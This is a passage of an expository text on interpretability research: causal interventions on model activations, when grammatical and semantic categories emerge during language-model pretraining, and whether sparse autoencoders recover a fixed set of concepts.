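Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information to choose the verb. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its output may be worse for the task, but the verb still matches a singular subject, so the intervention has probably damaged something else.

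The simplest way to remove a property is to erase its direction. If w is a direction of length 1 that a linear probe has found, and h is an activation vector, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

has nothing left along w. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), for example, w·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). In a real model a new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until new probes do no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. Erasing many directions could harm a model whatever they encode, so they compared the damage with that from erasing equally many random ones. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased grammatical number from a language model in a related experiment, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

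Erasure can show that a model needs some information, but not what it does with it. Swapping makes a more specific prediction. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and moves the part of the activations that carries the property from one run into the other. If g is the activation vector from the second input, the swap is

h′ = h + (w·g − w·h)w

With g = (1, −2), w·g is −1, and the vector (2, 1) becomes (0.2, −1.4). Both coordinates change, but the part of the vector at right angles to w, which may encode other properties, stays the same. The output should now be what the first input would have produced if it had the second input's value for this property.

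In Othello, we can work out in detail what should happen. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then two of your discs, then one of mine, with nothing beyond it, and no other row makes a move on the empty square legal. I may play there because doing so traps your two discs. Changing the nearer of your discs to "mine" makes the move illegal, because the disc next to the empty square is now mine. Changing the farther one leaves the move legal, with one disc trapped. Changing my disc to "yours" makes the move illegal, because I have no disc at the far end. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

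*Emergent World Representations* describes interventions that altered the board as the nonlinear probe read it. OthelloGPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, though the paper claims only that this works in certain situations. The intervention became much simpler once the "mine or yours" directions were known. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), adding a vector to the activations is enough to change what the model treats as the state of a square, and therefore which moves it predicts. This is good evidence that later layers use the encoded board, since the list of moves given to the model stayed the same.

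### From one property to an algorithm

A swap tests one property at a time. Researchers often have a more ambitious hypothesis, that the network carries out a particular algorithm with particular intermediate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this exact with causal abstraction. The algorithm has variables, and each variable has a counterpart in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable and changing its counterpart always give matching results:

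τ(result of network after i) = result of algorithm after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's states to values of the algorithm's variables.

Their main example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The learner sees two pairs of things and judges whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is "yes" for two identical shapes followed by two identical faces, and also for two different shapes followed by two different faces. One possible algorithm first determines whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

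A small network can do this, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Later units compute |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and the network answers "yes" if the result is 0. Given the input 0, 1, 1, 1, only h₂ is active, so the result is 1 and the answer is "no". Given 0, 0, 1, 0, only h₃ is active, and the answer is also "no". If we then run the first input but take the values of h₁ and h₂ from the second, where the first pair match, all four units are 0 and the answer is "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because it now has two matching pairs. The network can't have just copied the second input's answer, because both inputs gave "no". If we take only h₁ from the second input, the answer stays "no" and the prediction fails. So B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together.

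Trained networks rarely represent each of an algorithm's variables in a separate group of units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no group of units in a layer matched B₁ or B₂, but they could find the algorithm by rotating the layer's coordinates. The counterparts of B₁ and B₂ were directions or small subspaces that cut across many units. Distributed alignment search finds these automatically. It starts with arbitrary directions, swaps activations along them between many pairs of inputs, and compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions while the network's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Rodriguez and colleagues used this kind of search for their transplants between questions about daxable birds.

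### Can the activations be wrong?

A frog's nerve cell that responds to flies may occasionally respond to a bee, which seems like a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, the cell's response represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Philosophers usually answer that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that this function comes from a history of selection. Millière and Buckner apply this to networks, with training as the selection process. OthelloGPT's training favoured weights that predict legal moves, which depend on where the discs are. By that standard, activations that encode a disc as "yours" when it is "mine" are wrong.

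Harding tests the third condition by changing a model's activations after it makes an error. Suppose a language model rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word. A model whose activations carry no information about parts of speech can't misrepresent them in this sense, however badly it rates the sentence.

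Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse Harding's test by requiring an intervention that makes the model mistake an input for one with the property. This requirement is easier to satisfy, and the Othello experiments meet it because they made the model respond to a board that did not exist. To apply Harding's test, one would start with an illegal move that OthelloGPT predicted without intervention, check whether the probe gives the wrong state for a nearby square, correct the encoding of that square, and see whether the model stops predicting the move.

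Even with these tests, it is hard to establish what counts as an error. Suppose a network handles the same-or-different task perfectly, except that it treats one particular pair of unlike shapes as alike. Geiger and colleagues point out that a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception describes the network exactly, and that under this algorithm the network makes no error. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits less well. We might prefer it because it predicts more relative to its complexity, or because the system around the network treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

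*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition. It argues that a representation can be mostly inaccurate and still allow a system to succeed reliably in a limited domain, so we should not expect accuracy and success to go together. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. Harding would presumably reply that researchers always test a network on some task. The dispute matters little for concept-like categories, because their fourth mark, an effect on the output, is close to Harding's second condition, and a grouping can have that effect even if philosophers disagree about whether it represents anything.

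### One board or many rules of thumb

OthelloGPT meets the criteria for what Millière and Buckner call a minimal world model, because its activations mirror the structure of the board and its success depends on them. It may still lack a single, consistent picture of the board. If a probe were 99% accurate on each square and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right in only about 53% of positions (0.99⁶⁴). Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but a probe with high accuracy on individual squares could still produce many impossible boards.

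Later studies that Millière and Buckner cite found no single compact procedure for working out the board. The model seems to use a "bag of heuristics", many separate local rules that sometimes conflict but whose combined result is usually right. A simple rule might be that a square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played on it. Others might cover a capture in one row when a particular pair of moves came in a particular order. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe works even on an OthelloGPT with one layer. A single layer leaves little room for step-by-step computation, so a collection of shortcuts seems more likely than a faithful replay of the game.

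Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original interpretation. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with an accuracy of up to 99%. The features were very similar across models. These results make it less likely that the board representation is a product of the probe or a peculiarity of one model. However, they don't show how the models compute the board state, and seven models trained on the same game could learn similar shortcuts.

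The two findings can be reconciled because an intervention on a "mine or yours" direction changes the total after all the rules have contributed to it. If the predicted moves then change correctly, later layers rely on a board-like summary, whether one procedure or a thousand rules produced it. The intervention is the relevant evidence for whether the model has the category "my disc on F5", while the rules matter more for judging whether it will stay accurate in unusual positions. Neither finding is evidence about planning, and Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that OthelloGPT uses its board to try out future moves.

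### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Searching for directions that produce the predicted effect carries a risk that Makelov and colleagues identified. The search may find a direction that works by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. Three units are enough to show how. Let z be +1 for birds and −1 for everything else, and let the units and the output be

h = (z, 0, z) and y = h₃ + 2h₂

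The output always equals z, and only the third unit contributes to it. The first unit carries the category, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

The direction w = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units. Swapping a non-bird's value along w into a bird changes (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), so the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The swap would turn "bird" into "not a bird" every time, as predicted, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged. It works because the first unit carries the information about the category and the dormant second unit changes the output.

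A defender of these searches can reply that a direction isn't suspect just because part of it has no effect. The difference between birds and non-birds in this network is (2, 0, 2), which includes the ignored first unit. Swapping along that direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1), the state that a non-bird produces, whereas no input produces (0, −1, 1). One check is therefore whether the altered activations resemble any that the network produces on ordinary inputs. In a large model this is a matter of degree, because combining parts of the activations from two inputs nearly always gives a state that neither input would produce. A second check is to intervene separately on each component of the direction. Here, swapping the first or second unit alone does nothing, while swapping the third alone reverses the output.

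### Any algorithm in any network

Rotating a layer's coordinates is a mild, linear form of translation, but causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, any algorithm matches any network under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm by itself and put the results in new coordinates. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had similarly argued that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems carry out computations that nobody would want to attribute to them.

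The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* are more worrying than the proof, because the maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must work out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With nonlinear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the same-or-different task, they got over 80% in randomly initialised networks. The accuracy comes from the map rather than the network, which is the same problem with strong probes that this method was supposed to solve.

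For example, imagine a system that checks whether the first pair of inputs match, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no step that compares the second pair. But the second pair match exactly when the system's two results agree, so we can define B₂ as "the two results agree". With the right interventions, this B₂ behaves as the original algorithm requires. However, changing B₁ while keeping B₂ the same requires changing the first result and replacing the rule that computes the second. Geiger and colleagues use this system to illustrate why many people would deny that it carries out the algorithm, even though the mathematical definition allows it.

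They nevertheless accept the permissive definition. They argue that researchers can use any alignment to control the network, and that for one fixed set of inputs it's hard to see what more an explanation could offer. But researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, and a contrived map doesn't help them predict that. The claim therefore gets its content from restrictions on how researchers find and test the map.

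Researchers usually limit the map to rotations or other linear changes of coordinates, which leaves it little capacity to compute anything by itself. However, a linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. This limitation may matter little for language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes such a variable nonlinearly, although some features, such as days of the week, need more than one direction.

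Running the same search on a network with random weights serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network means little. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the score, since it indicates how much of the computation is done by the network rather than the map.

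The most demanding restriction is to test the map on kinds of input that weren't used to find it. If a child has the same-or-different algorithm for shapes and faces, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, the child should also succeed with arrows. Geiger and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025) that applies this idea to language models. The task was to say whether a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira lies between two numbers. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate the variables, and those variables helped them predict which new versions of a task a model would get right. Roughly, the model succeeded when the new input set the existing variable to the correct value. The same test applies to categories. If a direction for "bird" belongs to the network and not to the researcher's map, it should give the right value for birds that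 weren't used in training the probe or in the search.

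## When categories appear during language-model pretraining

A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because "keys" is plural. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) found that when this distinction appeared in Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, depended on how it was measured. A linear probe's ability to predict from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 297 of training. The model's preference for the right verb form improved fastest around step 1,414, after almost five times as much text.

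Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published 154 checkpoints for each, from random weights at step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens. Researchers can use checkpoints like these to find when a category appears by watching the model's output, by training a probe at each checkpoint, by fitting a single sparse dictionary to many checkpoints, or by measuring which changes in the activations would affect the loss most.

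### Verbs of giving and verbs of going

Psychologists disagree about how children learn classes of words. On the abstraction-first account, children learn general patterns early and apply them to individual verbs, sometimes wrongly, as when a child says "you can't happy me". On the exemplar-first account, they first store what they hear, and classes emerge gradually from many examples. Supporters of the exemplar-first account point out that young children often use a verb only with nouns they have heard it with.

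Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which order a language model follows. They took 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small and gave each one real sentences from Wikipedia that stopped just after "to the". Some contained one of 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell" or "grant", and others one of 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk" or "flee". A trained model expects a recipient after the first kind ("family", "public") and a place after the second ("airport", "scene"). Jian and Manning averaged the predictions for each verb over its sentences and compared verbs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions A and B with the average M = (A + B)/2, this is

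D = ½ Σ A ln(A/M) + ½ Σ B ln(B/M)

The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most ln 2 (about 0.69). Suppose the model expects a recipient 80% of the time after "give", 70% after "sell" and 20% after "go", and expects a place the rest of the time. The divergence is 0.007 between "give" and "sell" and 0.19 between "give" and "go".

The two classes separated 50 steps before verbs within either class began to diverge. If the model learned verb by verb, verbs of giving would have diverged from each other first and formed a class only later. A second comparison, of verbs followed by "with", set 16 such as "speak" and "meet" against 16 such as "spray" and "load". In that comparison, divergence between the classes and divergence within them began at the same time. The divergence between the classes peaked by step 3,000, while verbs within a class kept diverging until training ended at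 step 400,000.

The 50-step lead is small and could be partly statistical, because the test for classes pools comparisons among dozens of verbs and can detect a difference too slight to show up in the average divergence within a class. The absence of an earlier verb-by-verb stage in three training runs is better evidence. It also fits the theory of staged learning, in which a network learns widely shared patterns first.

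Jian and Manning built a baseline from word counts to see what exemplar-first learning would look like on the same text. They counted which words occurred near each verb and treated larger counts as later stages of training. Verbs of giving first diverged from one another, because each occurred near its own small set of words, and then converged as those sets came to overlap. Verbs in different classes were further apart than verbs in the same class only after this convergence. GPT-2 never went through an exemplar-first stage like this.

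This is evidence against a learner that keeps each verb's examples separate, but not against every exemplar theory. In Medin and Schaffer's version, similar stored examples all contribute to a judgement. Such a learner could use its examples of "grant" to predict what follows "give", and would show class-like behaviour early.

Other distinctions appeared in the same order in all three runs. Before step 100, the model distinguished verbs that need an object ("astounded") from verbs that don't ("fallen"). The verb classes came next, and relative clauses last. In "the person that they sold the land to", the model has to learn not to expect another noun after "to". It learned this at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs of giving. Jian and Manning note that the model might simply learn more frequent constructions first.

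The point in training at which a category seems to appear can also be an artefact of the test sentences. The model seemed to separate relative-clause sentences from ordinary ones at the very start of training because all the ordinary ones contained "thinks". The effect shrank when Jian and Manning varied that verb.

### The output layer also has to learn

A language model's output layer consists of unembeddings, one vector per token. Nava and Wyart found a tree of word meanings in these vectors, which start out random like the other weights. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding and the last activation vector, h. Suppose a model encodes a plural subject in the first coordinate of h, with h = (1, 0.2). If the unembedding for "are" minus the unembedding for "is" equals (0, −0.5), the model scores "is" higher by 0.1. If later training changes the difference to (1, 0), the model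 scores "are" higher by 1 with the same activations. The output improves even though the activations already distinguished singular from plural.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of delay in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last activations whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Unembeddings from later, intermediate checkpoints were no better at reading those activations. Probes given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance, so the first probe's accuracy depended partly on the model's processing of those tokens.

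Results from decoding early activations with the finished model's unembeddings are hard to interpret. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, this method raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final unembeddings to align them as closely as possible with the early ones. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how the two sets of coordinates were oriented relative to each other.

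Word categories became decodable from the unembeddings of Pythia-160M during the same early period. He et al. trained probes to detect 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from these vectors. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and by step 1,000 all 35 categories met the criterion for being decodable. For 33 of them, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency and length explained some of the early accuracy, but from step 512 the probes were more accurate than those properties alone could explain.

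He and colleagues then tested whether the output layer's learning speed affects this timing. They trained models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights and changed only the learning rate of the unembeddings. Quadrupling it moved the typical peak of an unembedding feature from step 64 to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128. The gap between what a probe could find and what the model's output expressed also closed sooner with the faster rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. One could easily mistake a difference in when two models' outputs express a category for a difference in when the models acquire it.

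This suggests another explanation for why GPT-2's predictions reflect verb classes before individual verbs. "Give" and "sell" have different vectors from step 0, so some of the model's activations distinguish them before any training. If the output layer first learns to separate words for people from words for places, predictions will differ by class even when the activations contain finer distinctions. Jian and Manning measured only predictions, so a probe at the same checkpoints could show whether the activations already contained useful information about individual verbs.

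### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Probes and output tests require researchers to choose a category in advance. A sparse autoencoder can suggest categories they did not think of, but two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn two different lists of latents, and matching the lists is unreliable. Crosscoders avoid the matching. The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues used to compare a base model with a chat model can be extended to any number of checkpoints t:

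f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)
âₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

For each token, the encoders E combine the activations aₜ from all the checkpoints into one list of latent strengths f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. A separate decoder Dₜ for each checkpoint then reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from f. Each latent therefore has one pattern of activity over the text, but its direction can change between checkpoints.

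The length of a latent's direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at a given checkpoint. Training penalises each latent's strength multiplied by that length, so the direction shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where it does not improve the reconstruction. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this interpretation with probes. A probe made fewer errors in detecting a feature at checkpoints where the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

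Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some latents were present in the random starting network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Their directions after that point were nearly at right angles to their earlier ones, and then rotated slowly. Most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

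The loss falls steeply well before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute this to a statistical phase, in which the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions quickly come to match these frequencies, and the loss approaches the lowest value that such counts alone allow. In the feature phase that follows, the model lowers the loss further by forming many sparse, overlapping features. Experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with the statistical phase. The output of Pythia-1B was closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and then moved away from them, although a probe could still recover a word's frequency from the activations.

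Within the feature phase, simpler features tended to appear earlier. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which become active when a word is repeated and help predict whatever followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because an induction mechanism needs information about previous tokens. But the trend is weak. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each latent's peak. If the ratings were perfect, complexity would account for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

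For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns appeared earlier in pretraining than latents marking the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important latents disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only those latents mostly preserved it.

### From single tokens to groups

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to ask which latents matter for agreement at different stages. They estimated how much removing a latent would reduce the model's preference for the right verb at each of three checkpoints, then divided by the sum of the three effects. If the effects are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for instance, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Here are four latents from Pythia-1B:

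| What activates the latent | About step 500 | About step 2,000 | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, as in "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training, many of the important latents responded to particular words or parts of words. Latents for groups of words became more important later, some of them long after accuracy on agreement had levelled off. The table also shows a partial reversal, as the latent for "woman" lost most of its importance and then regained some.

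BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed a similar development across languages. An early checkpoint had a latent for main verbs in English only, while later checkpoints had latents for grammatical roles that worked across several languages. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly before it rose, and it stayed lower for Arabic and Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the latents by hand, which involves some judgement. Three checkpoints are also too few to follow the change in detail.

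This can be compatible with Jian and Manning's finding that classes appear before individual verbs, because a latent that responds to one word can contribute to class-like behaviour. For example, three latents, for "vans", "elitists" and "keys", might each add 1 to the score of "are". The model would then predict "are" equally strongly after all three nouns. If one latent for plural nouns later replaced them and also added 1, the predictions would stay the same. Researchers looking at the model's output would find a class throughout, while those using a crosscoder would find single-token latents replaced by one for the group.

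The tests also differ in which early learning they can detect. All of Jian and Manning's sentences about giving and motion end with "to the", so a model that knew only which word tends to follow which would make the same predictions for both. A model could memorise thousands of word pairs during the statistical phase without affecting their measure. The earliest distinction they found, between verbs like "astounded" and "fallen", is the only one that depends on the word immediately before the prediction.

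Neither result settles the question for both behaviour and internal representations. GPT-2's predictions did not become specific to individual verbs before they reflected classes, which contradicts a simple exemplar-first account of its behaviour. Pythia's latents suggest that the internal mechanisms behind such behaviour often become more general over time. The results would conflict only if word-specific latents also produced word-specific predictions before the class appeared. Running both tests on the same words in the same model could reveal this, but these studies used different models and different grammatical distinctions.

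### Where the loss is sensitive

Probes and crosscoders can date when information becomes readable, but do not show whether that information affected the loss at the time. For this, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called Concept Energy. At each checkpoint they train a probe for a concept, such as part of speech, and take the subspace of directions that the probe uses. Then they compute the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which shows how a small change in the activations would alter the loss. The share of the gradient that falls within the probe's subspace U is

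π = Σ|Uᵀg|² / Σ|g|²

where the sums run over many positions in text. A random subspace with k of the d available dimensions would capture k/d on average, so they compare the two:

OE = log₂(π ÷ k/d)

An increase of 1 means that the share has doubled. Finally, they subtract the value for a control probe trained on random labels, the same kind of control that selectivity uses:

Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control)

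For example, a part-of-speech probe with 15 directions in a model with 1,024 dimensions would capture 1.5% of the gradient by chance. If it captures 5.9%, its OE is 2. If the control probe captures 2.9%, the control's OE is 1, which leaves a Concept Energy of 1.

Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were word statistics, four were syntactic and three concerned meaning, such as broad classes of nouns. For each concept, they compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the timing of the steepest rise in how well a probe could decode the concept. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one. Most of the remaining cases were ties.

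The comparison favours this order because it pairs the first of several possible peaks with the steepest rise. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues used the highest peak instead, it came before the steepest rise for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. When they used the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated, only 4 concepts in each model showed the expected order, with 5 ties and 3 reversals. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the peak at step 357 and the probe's steepest rise at step 297 counted as simultaneous.

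It therefore seems safer to conclude that the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept's directions early, at about the time the concept becomes decodable, than that the sensitivity comes first. The formula also squares the gradient, which removes its sign, so gradients that consistently push towards a better encoding can give the same Concept Energy as gradients that cancel out across sentences. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure is not evidence that the model uses a concept. It does show that the loss can remain sensitive to a concept, or become sensitive again, after a probe's accuracy has levelled off.

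### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tested whether the neurons responsible for a category keep that role once the model's behaviour has settled. Wilam recorded a prediction that they would before looking at the data. The study followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on computer code, through two trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", it identified the 5% of neurons that responded most specifically to that element.

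For 16 of these elements, Python's grammar restricts what comes next, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted it. The loss at those positions typically levelled off within the first 4% of training. At that point, removing the current 5% of neurons raised the loss by 0.25 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. By the end of training the difference was 0.40 nats, enough to reduce the probability of the right token by about a third. The model had become more dependent on these neurons while its predictions stayed about as good.

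But the neurons in the set kept changing for all 169 Python elements. Only 14% of the neurons chosen at the 4% mark were still in the set at the end, compared with 5% expected by chance. Measurement error can't explain this, because using two different sets of prompts at the same checkpoint gave sets of neurons that overlapped by 84%. Removing the early neurons from the finished model did not clearly do more damage than removing random ones. A linear probe could identify the elements almost perfectly throughout.

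Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set. Each element seems to have a larger pool of suitable neurons, with the most responsive ones changing over time. The sets for different forms of the same keyword also grew more alike. An indented "for" and an unindented "for" are different tokens in this model, and the overlap between their sets rose from 44% to 59% of the possible maximum. As with Bayazit and colleagues' latents, the sets came to depend less on the individual token and more on its role.

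Ge and colleagues' long-lasting latents are compatible with this drift. A crosscoder fits a new direction for each latent at every checkpoint, so a latent can keep the same pattern of activity while different neurons produce it. Ge and colleagues also studied the residual stream, which combines the contributions of many neurons. That a particular neuron did not respond to a category earlier in training is therefore no evidence that the category was absent then.

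It is not clear why the neurons keep changing. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant for most of training, which may have kept the weights moving even when this did little to reduce the loss. In a final stage with a falling learning rate, the neurons changed more slowly for all 169 elements, but the training data also changed in that stage.

### Are sudden onsets real?

A metric can jump even when the model changes gradually. If the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" rises steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 on every test sentence where "are" is correct, the probability of "are", out of the two, rises smoothly from 38% to 62%, but accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the midpoint. Jian and Manning chose divergence partly because it has no such threshold.

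Even with a smooth measure, researchers must decide when growth has begun. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, for example, growth is at first too slow to notice. Jian and Manning dated the onset of relative clauses to the step after which the average divergence stayed at least 0.01 above its starting level. A lower threshold would give earlier dates. So learning may have been under way for some time before a behaviour seems to appear suddenly.

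Crosscoders can also make gradual growth look more abrupt. The simple penalty in a basic sparse autoencoder lowers every feature's strength by λ/2, which reduces the weakest to zero. If λ is 0.4 and a feature grows through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the fitted strengths are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Ge and colleagues used a more complicated penalty that also suppresses weak features. They still found both gradual and abrupt growth, so the method probably does not impose the same growth pattern on every latent.

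Several measures with different weaknesses give evidence that something changes early in Pythia's training. Many latents begin to form and change direction around step 1,000. Using only the weights, He et al. found that the unembeddings reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between about steps 64 and 2,000. But Pythia's published checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000, so none of these studies could distinguish a change within a few steps from one spread over several hundred.

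Pythia's learning rate also rose gradually until step 1,430, which might have caused some of the shared timing. He and colleagues halved this warm-up period in one of their 31-million-parameter models, and the unembedding features still typically peaked at the same checkpoint. They trained only one such model, so the result may not apply to larger ones. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different design, the unembeddings seemed to reorganise between 1% and 3% of the way through training, but He and colleagues could not distinguish that pattern from chance.

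The largest models in these studies have about seven billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from models with between 100 million and 1.5 billion. Larger models may learn the same distinctions after less text, or represent them differently, so the step numbers may not apply to them. The tests also cover a limited range of categories. Most concern grammar, where researchers can easily construct sentences with a right and a wrong continuation. The 35 WordNet categories are closer to "bird" and "animal", but they are all broad. They became decodable by step 1,000, but this does not show whether the model distinguished animals from plants before it distinguished birds from fish.

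## Whether a network contains one fixed inventory of concepts

Ge and colleagues could follow latents through Pythia's training because they fitted one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Fitting it again from a different random start would probably have changed some of the latents. This would hardly affect when features seem to appear, but it matters for the idea that a trained network contains a fixed list of concepts.

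The idea of one fixed inventory combines three claims: the network's activations have one correct decomposition, its units are atomic (they don't break down into smaller ones), and another training run would yield the same units. Each claim can fail while the others hold. Red, green and blue values completely describe any colour on a screen, but so do hue, saturation and brightness, so a complete description need not be the only one. Chemists could all agree on a list of compounds, even though compounds break down into atoms. And a tool could yield the same units on every run because it made the same mistake each time.

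### Larger dictionaries find more latents, and narrower ones

The number of latents researchers give a sparse autoencoder affects which latents it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A latent for base64 text in a small autoencoder split into three latents in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Another large autoencoder had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

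Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, a method they call stitching, to test whether the latents add missing information or divide existing information more finely. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 1) and the small autoencoder reconstructs it as (1, 0), a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error because it supplies the missing information. Adding one that contributes another (1, 0) gives (2, 0) and raises the error to 2 because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. When a latent raises the error in this way, they replace the similar latents in the small autoencoder with the larger one's versions.

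They applied this to eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. Adding a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller one's reconstructions if the latent's cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smallest autoencoder's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the second-smallest.

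Small dictionaries are incomplete, and enlarging them adds latents for concepts they missed. But larger dictionaries also replace broad latents with narrower ones, and on average this improved the reconstructions too. Researchers therefore can't use reconstruction error to decide when a dictionary has captured a fixed inventory of concepts. Whether "mathematics" or "algebra" is the correct unit depends on what they want to use it for.

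Some latents in the larger dictionaries appeared to combine several latents from a smaller one. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every combination, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. The pressure towards sparsity therefore favours the nine, even though they add no information.

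### A latent for Einstein

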